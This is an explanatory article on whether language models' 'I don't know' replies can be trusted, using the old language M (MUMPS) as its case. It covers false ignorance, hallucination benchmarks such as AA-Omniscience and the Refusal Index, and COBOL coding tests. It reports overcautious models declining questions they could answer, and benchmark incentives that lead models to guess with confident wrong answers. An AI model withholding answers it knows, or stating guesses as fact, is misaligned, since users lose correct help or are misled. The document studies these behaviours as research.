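# Testing what language models know about obscure technical facts, and whether their "I don't know" can be trusted

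## Three reasons a chatbot may say it does not know

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. Researchers test what a chatbot has retained from its training text by asking closed-book questions, which it must answer without search, tools or supplied documents. It may answer correctly, answer wrongly, or say that it does not know or cannot be sure. An "I don't know" is hard to interpret, and hardest for questions about the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text.

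Old technical systems are full of such facts. M, or MUMPS, is a programming language with a built-in database that began at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1966, and many American hospital record systems still run on it. Suppose a programmer inherits some M code and asks a chatbot why people stopped using the function `$NEXT`, and the chatbot replies that its knowledge of M is limited and it cannot say for certain. The question has a short answer. `$NEXT` steps through the entries of an array, and according to the manual of GT.M, one implementation of M, it returns the same result when it reaches an entry numbered -1 as when it runs out of entries, so a program cannot tell the two apart. Its replacement, `$ORDER`, avoids this problem in GT.M by returning an empty string when no entries are left.

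A chatbot may say it does not know a fact because it never learned it. It may also have stored the fact in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but failed to recall it when asked. Researchers distinguish encoding, which is storing a fact, from recall, which is producing it in answer to an ordinary question. Third, the reply may be a trained disclaimer, a habit of hedging on questions that look obscure. A model with this habit may hedge whether or not it could recite the fact, so evidence of the habit does not show whether the model has stored it.

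The programmer can reword the question, repeat it in a new conversation, or ask for a forced answer, which is a best guess given after the model has declined. The results should differ depending on why the model declined.

| Explanation | Reworded | Repeated | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Still a disclaimer, or a guess | Guesses vary from run to run | Wrong, apart from luck |
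| Stored but not recalled | New wording alone does little; a cue or surrounding text may help | The fact turns up in some runs | Right more often than luck allows |
| Trained disclaimer over a fact the model can recall | The disclaimer may come and go | A disclaimer in some runs, the same right answer in others | Right at once, and consistently |

A model that does not know an answer tends to guess differently each time it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. But a model can also repeat the same guess when a question has an obvious default answer. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) noticed that models asked for the colour of something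 often answer red. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when one answer is much more common than others of its kind.

The entry on rewording may surprise people who have got a better answer from a chatbot by rephrasing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared wording close to the source text with more natural wording across 13 models, in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant effect. The direction of the question and the surrounding context did matter. For M, that would mean asking which function `$ORDER` replaced as well as which function replaced `$NEXT`, or supplying the paragraph of the manual that leads up to the fact.

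Setting what the model can produce against what it says about itself gives four outcomes:

| | Answers as if it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Can produce the fact | Right answer | False ignorance |
| Cannot produce the fact | Hallucination | Accurate stated ignorance |

A hallucination is a false answer that a model states as fact. In false ignorance, a model says it does not know something that it can answer correctly when asked another way. A programmer can catch a hallucination by checking the manual, but false ignorance provides no answer to check, which may be why it has received less attention. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience do at least count wrong answers separately from abstentions, where the model declines to answer.

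Whether a model "can produce" a fact, the phrase used in the row labels, depends on how hard the tester tries. Calderon and colleagues collect eight responses to each question and require more than half of the gradable ones to be right. A tester who accepted one success in eight would find more false ignorance, but would also count more lucky guesses as knowledge. The table's top row is also simplified, because a model that produces a fact in one setting may give a wrong answer in another.

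### How facts enter a model

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It has no separate step for storing facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model with public training data, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to their training. They then tracked the probability that the model gave to the key phrase of each fact. Each exposure raised the probability, which then fell over the following steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. If a fact recurs often enough, its probability rises a little further each time. From the rate of forgetting, Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a limit on how far apart mentions of a fact can be for the model to learn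 it. Beyond that limit, the model loses the gain from one mention before it sees the next, and more pretraining of the same kind never enables it to produce the fact. They extrapolated the threshold from planted facts and expect it to vary between kinds of fact.

They also found that models forgot faster after seeing the same passage ten times than after seeing ten paraphrases. This matters for technical documentation because the web may hold a dozen copies of a manual page but hardly any independent explanations of it.

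Two earlier studies had established the pattern that Chang and colleagues set out to explain. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model at the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with ten thousand. To test whether the rare questions were just harder, they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both versions of the model did badly on those that had had few.

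Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often people write about a subject. On the 4,000 least popular questions, three models of increasing size scored 15%, 16% and 19%. They concluded that making models larger mostly helps with popular facts.

That conclusion is now out of date, at least for encyclopedic facts. Calderon and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalls 63.3% and 84.6% respectively when it answers without thinking (first generating text to work on the question). On this evidence, rarity now reduces recall more than storage. But developers tend to include even little-read Wikipedia pages in training data, and a quirk of `$NEXT` may be much rarer in that data than the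 facts on those pages.

Small models show the older pattern clearly. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, with a record of every mention of every entity. The models correctly answered about 7% of PopQA questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. They also learned facts better from text that names an entity than from text that calls it "the team" or "they". Models may well have similar trouble learning about a language whose name is a single letter.

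### What post-training and sampling change

Pretraining by itself gives a model little reason to admit a gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower bound on its errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

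Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are off. For birthdays, *m* is 364, the number of wrong dates per person. If *s* is 20% and *N* is one billion, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a model with *δ* near zero errs at least 19% of the time, even if its training text contains no mistakes. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would have to predict its training text badly.

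Post-training is the later stage that turns this text predictor into an assistant, through example answers and rewards for good replies. It can make a model more or less willing to say "I don't know". The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes models learning to hedge or abstain on obscure questions because wrong answers reduce their reward. Kalai and colleagues stress that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants a high score does better with a model that guesses. Willingness to abstain differs even between models from the same company. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often, makes far fewer errors and has slightly lower accuracy.

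An experiment in the same paper shows how a sensible rule for abstaining can make a model say it does not know when it had the right answer. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, and withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers dropped from about 28% to 9%, but the share of right answers also dropped, from 71% to 61%. About one question in ten went from a right answer to an abstention. Most users would probably accept that trade, but they could not tell from an abstention whether the withheld answer was right or wrong.

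A chatbot may also say it does not know by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and one particular wrong answer has 40%. Software that always picks the most likely option will never give the right answer, but eight random draws will include it at least once 94% of the time. Common settings also discard the least likely fragments before drawing, and Badhe and colleagues point out that these may include the correct answer to a rare question. Disclaimers are drawn the same way, so one disclaimer about `$NEXT` is only a single sample of the model's possible replies.

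### Calibration and AUC

Whether to trust a model's "I don't know" depends partly on its confidence, which has two easily confused measures. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

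AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose a model gives two right answers at 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones at 70% and 20%. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

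The earlier 100 answers, all given at 70% confidence, are perfectly calibrated, but their AUC is 0.5 because the right and wrong answers have the same confidence. The confidence figure therefore doesn't help pick out the 30 mistakes.

A subtler version of this matters more for M. A model might answer 100 questions about the popular language Python with 90% confidence and 100 about M with 30% confidence, and be right at exactly those rates. It is calibrated, and its AUC over all 200 answers is a respectable 0.81. Within M, however, its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Its hedge fairly warns a programmer that it does badly on M as a whole, but doesn't help them judge its answer to a particular question about `$NEXT`.

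### Why legacy systems are a hard case

M, also called MUMPS, has had many versions. The US National Bureau of Standards (1976) published a MUMPS standard as a handbook. By *M Standard 1990* (1990), the MUMPS Development Committee was warning programmers that the next revision might drop `$NEXT`, and it had changed `$TEXT`, which returns lines of source code, to keep their indentation. The committee's draft of *M Standard 1995* (1994) was titled simply M. Vendors added dialects such as Caché ObjectScript, which extends the standard language, and MIIS, the version behind Meditech's hospital systems, which split off early and stayed proprietary. Even the GT.M manual's entry on `$NEXT` states both that the current standard retains the function for compatibility and that the standard has removed it.

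The right answer often depends on the version of M, so a chatbot that replies "it depends which M you mean" may be giving the best answer available. A careless grader would count that reply as "I don't know". A fair test of M has to name the version in each question.

There is also much less public text about M than about popular languages, and its vocabulary overlaps with theirs. `NEXT` closes a loop in BASIC, `ORDER BY` sorts results in the database language SQL, and Microsoft has a data-query language that is also called M. According to Badhe and colleagues, a model can often reduce its training error on a rare fact by predicting a common continuation instead. A model asked about M is therefore likely to give a fluent answer that describes some other language.

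Search helps the programmer a good deal. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small model even in 2022, one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, it outperformed a version of the far larger GPT-3 answering without retrieved text. A current chatbot that retrieves the manual page should have little trouble with `$NEXT`. But it could give the same answer even if its training data contained nothing about M, so anyone trying to find out why it said it did not know has to turn search off.

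## AA-Omniscience: scoring right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" together

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult closed-book questions that measures how much a model knows and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions. The benchmark's main score gives "I don't know" less credit than a right answer but more than a wrong one.

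### Writing and grading the questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It filters out questions that are too similar, too easy or ambiguous, judging difficulty partly by trying each question on models from many developers. The aim is that only an expert in the field would know the answer.

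The agent also rewrites questions that depend too much on their source. In one draft, the question was what error "the example of super.prop" throws, which makes sense only to someone looking at the right manual page. The agent changed it to which type of error JavaScript throws when code uses the `delete` operator on `super.prop`. It dropped a question about the Python 3.13 documentation's last-modified date, which even a Python expert would have no reason to know. Each question must include the context it needs, such as a version number.

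The example software questions that Jackson and colleagues print are about Python, its numerical library NumPy, and JavaScript, all very widely used. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of software scores by programming language, but it rescales the scores within each language, so that the best model for that language is green and the worst is red. The chart can therefore help someone choose a model for a given language, but it can't show whether models in general know less about one language than another. The test also favours recent facts and the latest versions of sources, so a question about the flaw in `$NEXT` is unlikely.

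The instructions tell each model to give only the answer or to make clear that it doesn't know, since not knowing is better than being wrong. They don't include how many points a wrong answer loses.

A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is graded correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the question is graded as not attempted.

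Some of the grader's rules affect what the scores mean. If the right answer is NumPy version 1.5.0, the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect, so a few of the benchmark's hallucinations are near misses. In another example, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment but names two possible people, one of them correct. The grader marks this as not attempted, so some of the benchmark's abstentions contain partial knowledge. A reply that asks for more context also counts as not attempted, and so would "it depends which M you mean".

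### Three scores from four grades

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define three scores:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score in AA-Omniscience, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 40 right, 5 partially right and 10 wrong, and declines 45. Its accuracy is 40% and its net score is 40 − 10 = 30. Its hallucination rate is the 10 wrong answers divided by the 60 questions it didn't get fully right, or 16.7%.

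The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. It is easy to confuse with the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is about 18% in the example, where the model attempted 55 questions and got 10 wrong.

A model can also get a better hallucination rate by withholding facts it could have recalled. Suppose the same model now answers ten of the questions it had declined, and gets all ten right. Accuracy rises to 50% and the net score to 40, but the hallucination rate also rises, from 16.7% to 20%, because the same ten wrong answers are now divided by 50 instead of 60.

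### When guessing pays

Under the net score, a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) points from giving it, which is positive only if *q* is above 50%. (This leaves out partially correct answers, which also score zero. With those included, answering pays whenever a right answer is more likely than a wrong one.)

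For a penalty of *k* points, the expected score is *q* − *k*(1 − *q*), and answering pays when

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

A test designer who wants models to answer only above some confidence *t* can therefore set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*). Kalai and colleagues propose this rule in their 2025 paper. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two thirds.)

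With no penalty, the threshold falls to zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues see this incentive to guess in most benchmarks and argue that it is a main reason hallucinations survive post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chat messages on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains made-up details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case and adds that language models used as graders sometimes accept fluent wrong answers, which strengthens the incentive to guess.

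Kalai and colleagues doubt that new hallucination tests will change much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. A model can then adjust to the threshold, so a single model can do best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, it has to guess how cautious to be.

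AA-Omniscience follows only part of this proposal, because it penalizes wrong answers without telling the model how large the penalty is. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure is following its instructions reasonably, but it can expect a lower net score than an equally knowledgeable model that answers whenever it is at least 51% sure. Some differences in net score may therefore come from how models interpret the instructions.

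There is some disagreement over which tests should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would add penalties to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. But Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from work such as coding a new feature, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. That distinction seems sound where tests can catch a bad patch, but a programmer given a wrong account of `$NEXT` may have no test to catch the error.

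### From launch to December 2026

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The table compares four of these 36 models with the leader in December 2026. Each figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row, using the fact that the net score is the accuracy minus the percentage of all questions answered wrongly.

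| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (launch) | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (launch) | 39% | 64% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high setting (launch) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (launch) | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum setting (December 2026) | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at launch because it gave fewer wrong answers than Grok 4 and GPT-5, which answered slightly more questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but it answered so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus also had the best net score in software engineering, while other models led in business, health and science.

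The December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page for a revised version of the test. By October 2026 many of the original questions had become too easy to separate the models. Artificial Analysis removed these, along with the 600 questions it had published at launch. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones, bringing the total to 3,000, and it now uses a different model to grade the answers. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the rise in the best net score from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress.

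Nearly all of that progress is in knowledge. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79 correctly, answers 12 wrongly, and declines or gets partly right the other 9. When it lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus on the older questions. The share of its answers that are wrong is more useful to a user, and it is only about 13% on these hard questions. More thinking seems to help a little, since the same model scores 65 and 64 at the next two lower settings.

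Other developers' models have much lower hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has about 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with model size, so LFM3-1.7B probably gets its low rate by declining to answer most questions.

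Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy contributes 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. Because giving a right answer instead of "I don't know" raises the hallucination rate, a model near the top of the table can lose points in the index by doing so. For example, a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined gets 10.04 out of 15 points from these two parts. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its total falls to 10.00.

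### What a low hallucination rate can hide

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. Suppose the earlier model, with 45 abstentions, would get only 3 of those questions right if it had to answer. Its judgement is good, because it declined very few questions that it could have answered. A second model with identical grades might get 25 of its 45 right, so more than half of its abstentions would be false ignorance. Both models would have an accuracy of 40%, a net score of 30 and a hallucination rate of 16.7%.

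Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% leaves this question open. Its net score is at most 64, because Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places and the lowest of those scores is 64, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. On the remaining third or more of the questions, it nearly always declined or gave a partial answer. It may well never have learned those facts, or it may have been able to recall many of them.

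Excessive caution does lower the net score, because a model misses a point each time it withholds a correct answer. At launch this effect was too small to matter much. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the break-even confidence from 50% to a third.

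The test also asks each question only once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that a model's overall score barely changes across ten repeated runs. But the overall score can stay steady while replies to individual questions change, if about as many switch from an answer to an abstention as switch the other way. So a steady score doesn't show that a model that declined a question once would decline it again.

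### Whether refusals fall on the right questions

To separate good judgement from caution, a researcher needs to know how the model would have done on the questions it declined. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* by running each test twice. In the first run, a model could answer or decline. In the second, they gave it only the questions it had declined and told it to answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups: answered correctly, answered wrongly, declined then answered correctly, or declined then answered wrongly.

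They calculate a Refusal Index from these counts. In principle, the index is the correlation between two rankings of the questions, one by how likely the model is to refuse them and one by how likely it is to get them wrong. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

Two runs don't reveal those probabilities directly, because each question yields just one refusal or answer. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that every question has a hidden score for how refusable it is and another for how hard it is, and that the two scores together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The model refuses when the first score passes a cutoff, and it errs when the second passes another. They find the correlation *ρ* between the scores that best fits the four counts, and convert it to the rank correlation:

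Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2)

They also tried three other statistical shapes in place of the bell curve, and none fitted the data as well on average.

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and, when made to answer those too, gets 50 of the 100 wrong. If 25 of its wrong answers are on questions it had declined, its refusals are no better than random, and the index is 0. The index rises to 0.30 if 30 are, 0.57 if 35 are, 0.80 if 40 are, and 1 if all 50 are. An index of 0.52 would mean that about 16 of the 50 refusals were on questions the model could answer correctly.

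The best score that any of the 16 models achieved on SimpleQA was 0.52. Some of the results:

| Model | Declined | Right answers, share of all questions | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 5% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 41% | 8% | 0.12 |

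Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite declined four in ten questions, but its choice of which to decline was not much better than chance. Those refusals would still have lowered its hallucination rate almost as much as well-chosen ones.

A model's accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index, and Pan and colleagues found no strong link with model size, while the developer mattered more. Both Claude models did better than their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. This is some reason to think that Claude models' low hallucination rates at the launch of AA-Omniscience came partly from judgement, although the two tests covered different Claude models.

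The differences in refusal rates also complicate the argument of Kalai and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI could see the same public benchmarks, most of which rewarded guessing, yet Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and GPT-4.1 declined 6%. Scoring rules may well push developers towards models that guess, but developers can evidently still make very different choices in post-training.

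Asking a model to be more careful makes it decline more questions but hardly improves its choice of which ones to decline. Pan and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, from mild to very cautious, each with matching example replies. Across the five models for which they report the comparison, the refusal rate typically varied by 39% of its average, and the Refusal Index by only 9%. A programmer who tells a chatbot to answer only if it is certain about M should therefore expect fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones.

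Pan and colleagues checked the Refusal Index against a slower method, in which they asked each question 100 times and treated the share of attempts that produced an answer as the model's confidence. Across models, the AUC of that confidence correlated at 0.85 with the index, which is good evidence that two runs capture much of what 100 would. But the individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude 3.5 Haiku runs from 0.41 to 0.63, and the printed interval for Gemma-3-12B, from −0.07 to 0.19, doesn't contain its estimate of 0.25. All 16 models are also well behind those at the top of the current AA-Omniscience table.

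A high Refusal Index doesn't rule out excessive caution either. The index compares rankings, so it measures whether a model declines the harder questions first and is largely unaffected by how many the model declines. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares the top score even though it declined 93% of the questions. The method also allows one forced answer per question and counts a second refusal as wrong, so it misses facts that a model can recall only on some attempts.

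The index also needs a fairly large test, with about 25% more questions than simpler measures need for the same stability. Someone with a hundred questions about M would learn more by counting the questions that the chatbot declines and then answers correctly.

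## Legacy and esoteric programming languages: what code tests show about factual knowledge

Most published tests of language models on old or obscure programming languages have the model write or explain code, and few test its knowledge of facts. Scores on the coding tests don't reliably show how much a model knows about a language like M, because a chat about an old language draws on four abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

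| Ability | Example in M | What the model has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Stating facts | Say which function replaced `$NEXT`, and why | The question alone |
| Reading code | Explain what `SET X=$ORDER(^PAT(X))` does | The code |
| Writing code | Write a loop that lists every entry in `^PAT` | A description of the task |
| Working from a manual | Write the same loop with the manual's page on `$ORDER` at hand | The task and the rules |

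Stating facts is the only task that tests recall alone. The line of code in the second row contains clues to its meaning, such as the word "order". Writing code from memory requires knowledge of the language and skill at breaking a problem into steps. If the model has a manual, the task tests mostly that skill, because the manual supplies the facts.

### Reading M and mainframe assembler

The main study of how well models read M, *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now long out of date: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The models wrote comments for real programs in M and in IBM mainframe assembler, a low-level language in which each instruction typically does one small operation. The M code was a 78-file module of VistA, the record system of the US Veterans Health Administration, with 5,107 lines and 235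 comments by its developers. The assembler code was zFAM, a file manager that Walmart has made public, with 12 files, 13,344 lines and 7,097 comments.

When Diggs and colleagues asked models for comments, the models often also rewrote the code. M programmers may put five or six statements on one line, and a model would split the line and comment on each part. The researchers therefore replaced every original comment with a labelled placeholder and asked only for the text to fill each one.

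Four reviewers with M experience and five mainframe specialists then rated a sample of the comments, including the developers' own, for truth, readability, completeness and usefulness. On M, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 9.1 out of 10 for truth, and Claude 3 Sonnet was the only model to score above 7 for usefulness. On assembler, no model scored above 7 for anything except readability. The best model scored 6.5 for truth, compared with 7.3 for the developers' comments. The assembler scores are less reliable because the specialists hardly agreed with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.22 for truth, compared with 0.73 for the M reviewers.

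So models could already read ordinary M fairly well in 2024. This is weaker evidence of what they had memorised, because a model can often infer a line's meaning from the names in it and the lines around it. A model that had never learned about the flaw in `$NEXT` could still correctly comment that a line fetches the next record. VistA is also public, so the models may have seen this code in training, with its original comments.

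### Reading and writing COBOL

Later work on COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that many banks and governments still use, compares reading and writing more directly. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models translate 143 short programs between COBOL and Java, a widely used language, in both directions. They also used COBOLEval, a set of 146 tasks that require writing a COBOL program from a description. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

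| Model | COBOL to Java | Java to COBOL | COBOL from a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 2.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 89.5% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 3.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| COBOL-Coder-14B | 83.9% | 34.9% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o turned 85% of the COBOL programs into working Java, so it could evidently follow most of them and knew more about the language than one would guess from its attempts to write it. The Java figures may slightly overstate how well it reads COBOL, because the programs solve problems from HumanEval, a widely copied set of Python exercises. A model can recognise one of these exercises and write the solution without following every line of the COBOL.

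COBOL-Coder is Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training on COBOL programs and on 153,415 questions and answers drawn from textbooks and websites. This raised its score on COBOLEval from 2.7% to 49.3%, but the gain may not come entirely from learning facts about COBOL. Only 8% of the original model's Java translations compiled, although Qwen2.5-Coder normally writes good Java. Something else was going wrong, perhaps the format of its replies, and the extra training may have fixed that too.

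GPT-4o wrote most of COBOL-Coder's training programs by translating Java into COBOL and using the compiler's error messages to repair the results. Dau and colleagues kept the programs that compiled and seemed to match the original Java. COBOL-Coder then solved three times as many tasks as GPT-4o did on its first attempt. GPT-4o's score therefore understates the COBOL it can write when it has Java to translate and error messages to work from. However, COBOL-Coder solved only two of 46 harder, business-style tasks.

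### What goes wrong when models write COBOL

Only 41.8% of GPT-4o's programs for COBOLEval compiled. In *COBOLAssist*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) sorted 980 compiler errors in COBOL written by three models. The largest group, 35.1%, were mistakes in program structure, such as declaring a section twice when COBOL allows it only once. Another 17.2% were misuses of built-in functions. For example, the remainder of a division in COBOL is `FUNCTION MOD(A B)`, but a model wrote the equivalent of `A MOD B`, as a programmer would in BASIC. M's overlapping vocabulary can lead to the same kind of mistake.

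The 17.2% is a share of all errors, not an error rate, and Dau and colleagues did not group the functions by how often they appear in public code. The figure therefore can't show how quickly accuracy falls as functions become rarer. Testing that would require comparing common and rare functions of the same language in tasks of similar difficulty.

Dau and colleagues also compare the models' errors with those of human programmers. Only the models misused built-in functions or left out block endings such as `END-IF`, which Dau and colleagues take as a sign that models understand COBOL less well than people do. But their human data come from a study published in 1974. COBOL gained `END-IF` in its 1985 standard and built-in functions in a 1989 amendment, so the programmers in that study could not have made either mistake. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models, though it shows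 how easily even specialists can mix up versions of an old language.

The more useful part of the study let models revise their programs. In one condition, the researchers asked a model to improve its program without telling it what was wrong. In the other, they gave it the compiler's error messages for up to three rounds.

| GPT-4o on COBOLEval | Programs that compile | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
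| First attempt | 41.8% | 16.4% |
| Revised without error messages | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| Revised with error messages | 95.9% | 29.5% |

In the middle row, GPT-4o received no new information about COBOL, yet the share of its programs that compiled rose by 13 percentage points. Apart from some lucky edits, it must already have stored the rules it broke the first time. Error messages helped far more, but that improvement is harder to interpret. For the faulty `MOD`, the compiler reports only an unexpected identifier, so a model that then writes `FUNCTION MOD` must have recalled the correct form. For other errors, the message may contain the correction.

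Compiling is also a poor guide to whether a program works, because code can follow all of COBOL's rules and still do the wrong thing. Mainframer-34B, an earlier model with special training in COBOL, wrote programs that compiled 74.7% of the time but solved only 10.3% of the tasks. After GPT-4o repaired the programs, 97.9% compiled, but they still solved only 11.7% of the tasks.

### Longer legacy tasks

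The general models in both COBOL studies are old by the standards of late 2026. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tests somewhat newer ones in coding agents, which let models edit files and run programs as they work. It reports results for 12 combinations of model and agent on hundreds of tasks in COBOL, Fortran, BASIC, assembler and old versions of Java and C, but not M. Factory, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent called Droid and promotes it in the announcement, so the comparisons between agents deserve some caution.

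GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest overall (42.5%) and on COBOL (34.8%). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 18.1% of the COBOL tasks. The announcement also describes agents' ability to fix and write COBOL as near zero, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Across the benchmark, agents were about twice as good at fixing bugs as at writing new features, and about twice as good at writing new features as at moving a program to another language.

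The Fortran results resemble those for translating COBOL exercises. Agents translated Fortran programs into C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, and Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in writing the old language, not understanding it. Yet the agents rarely managed to translate COBOL programs into Java, Rust or C++, so being able to read a short COBOL exercise evidently doesn't mean being able to read a payroll system. These translation tasks can involve unusual number formats, old character codes and business rules recorded only in the program.

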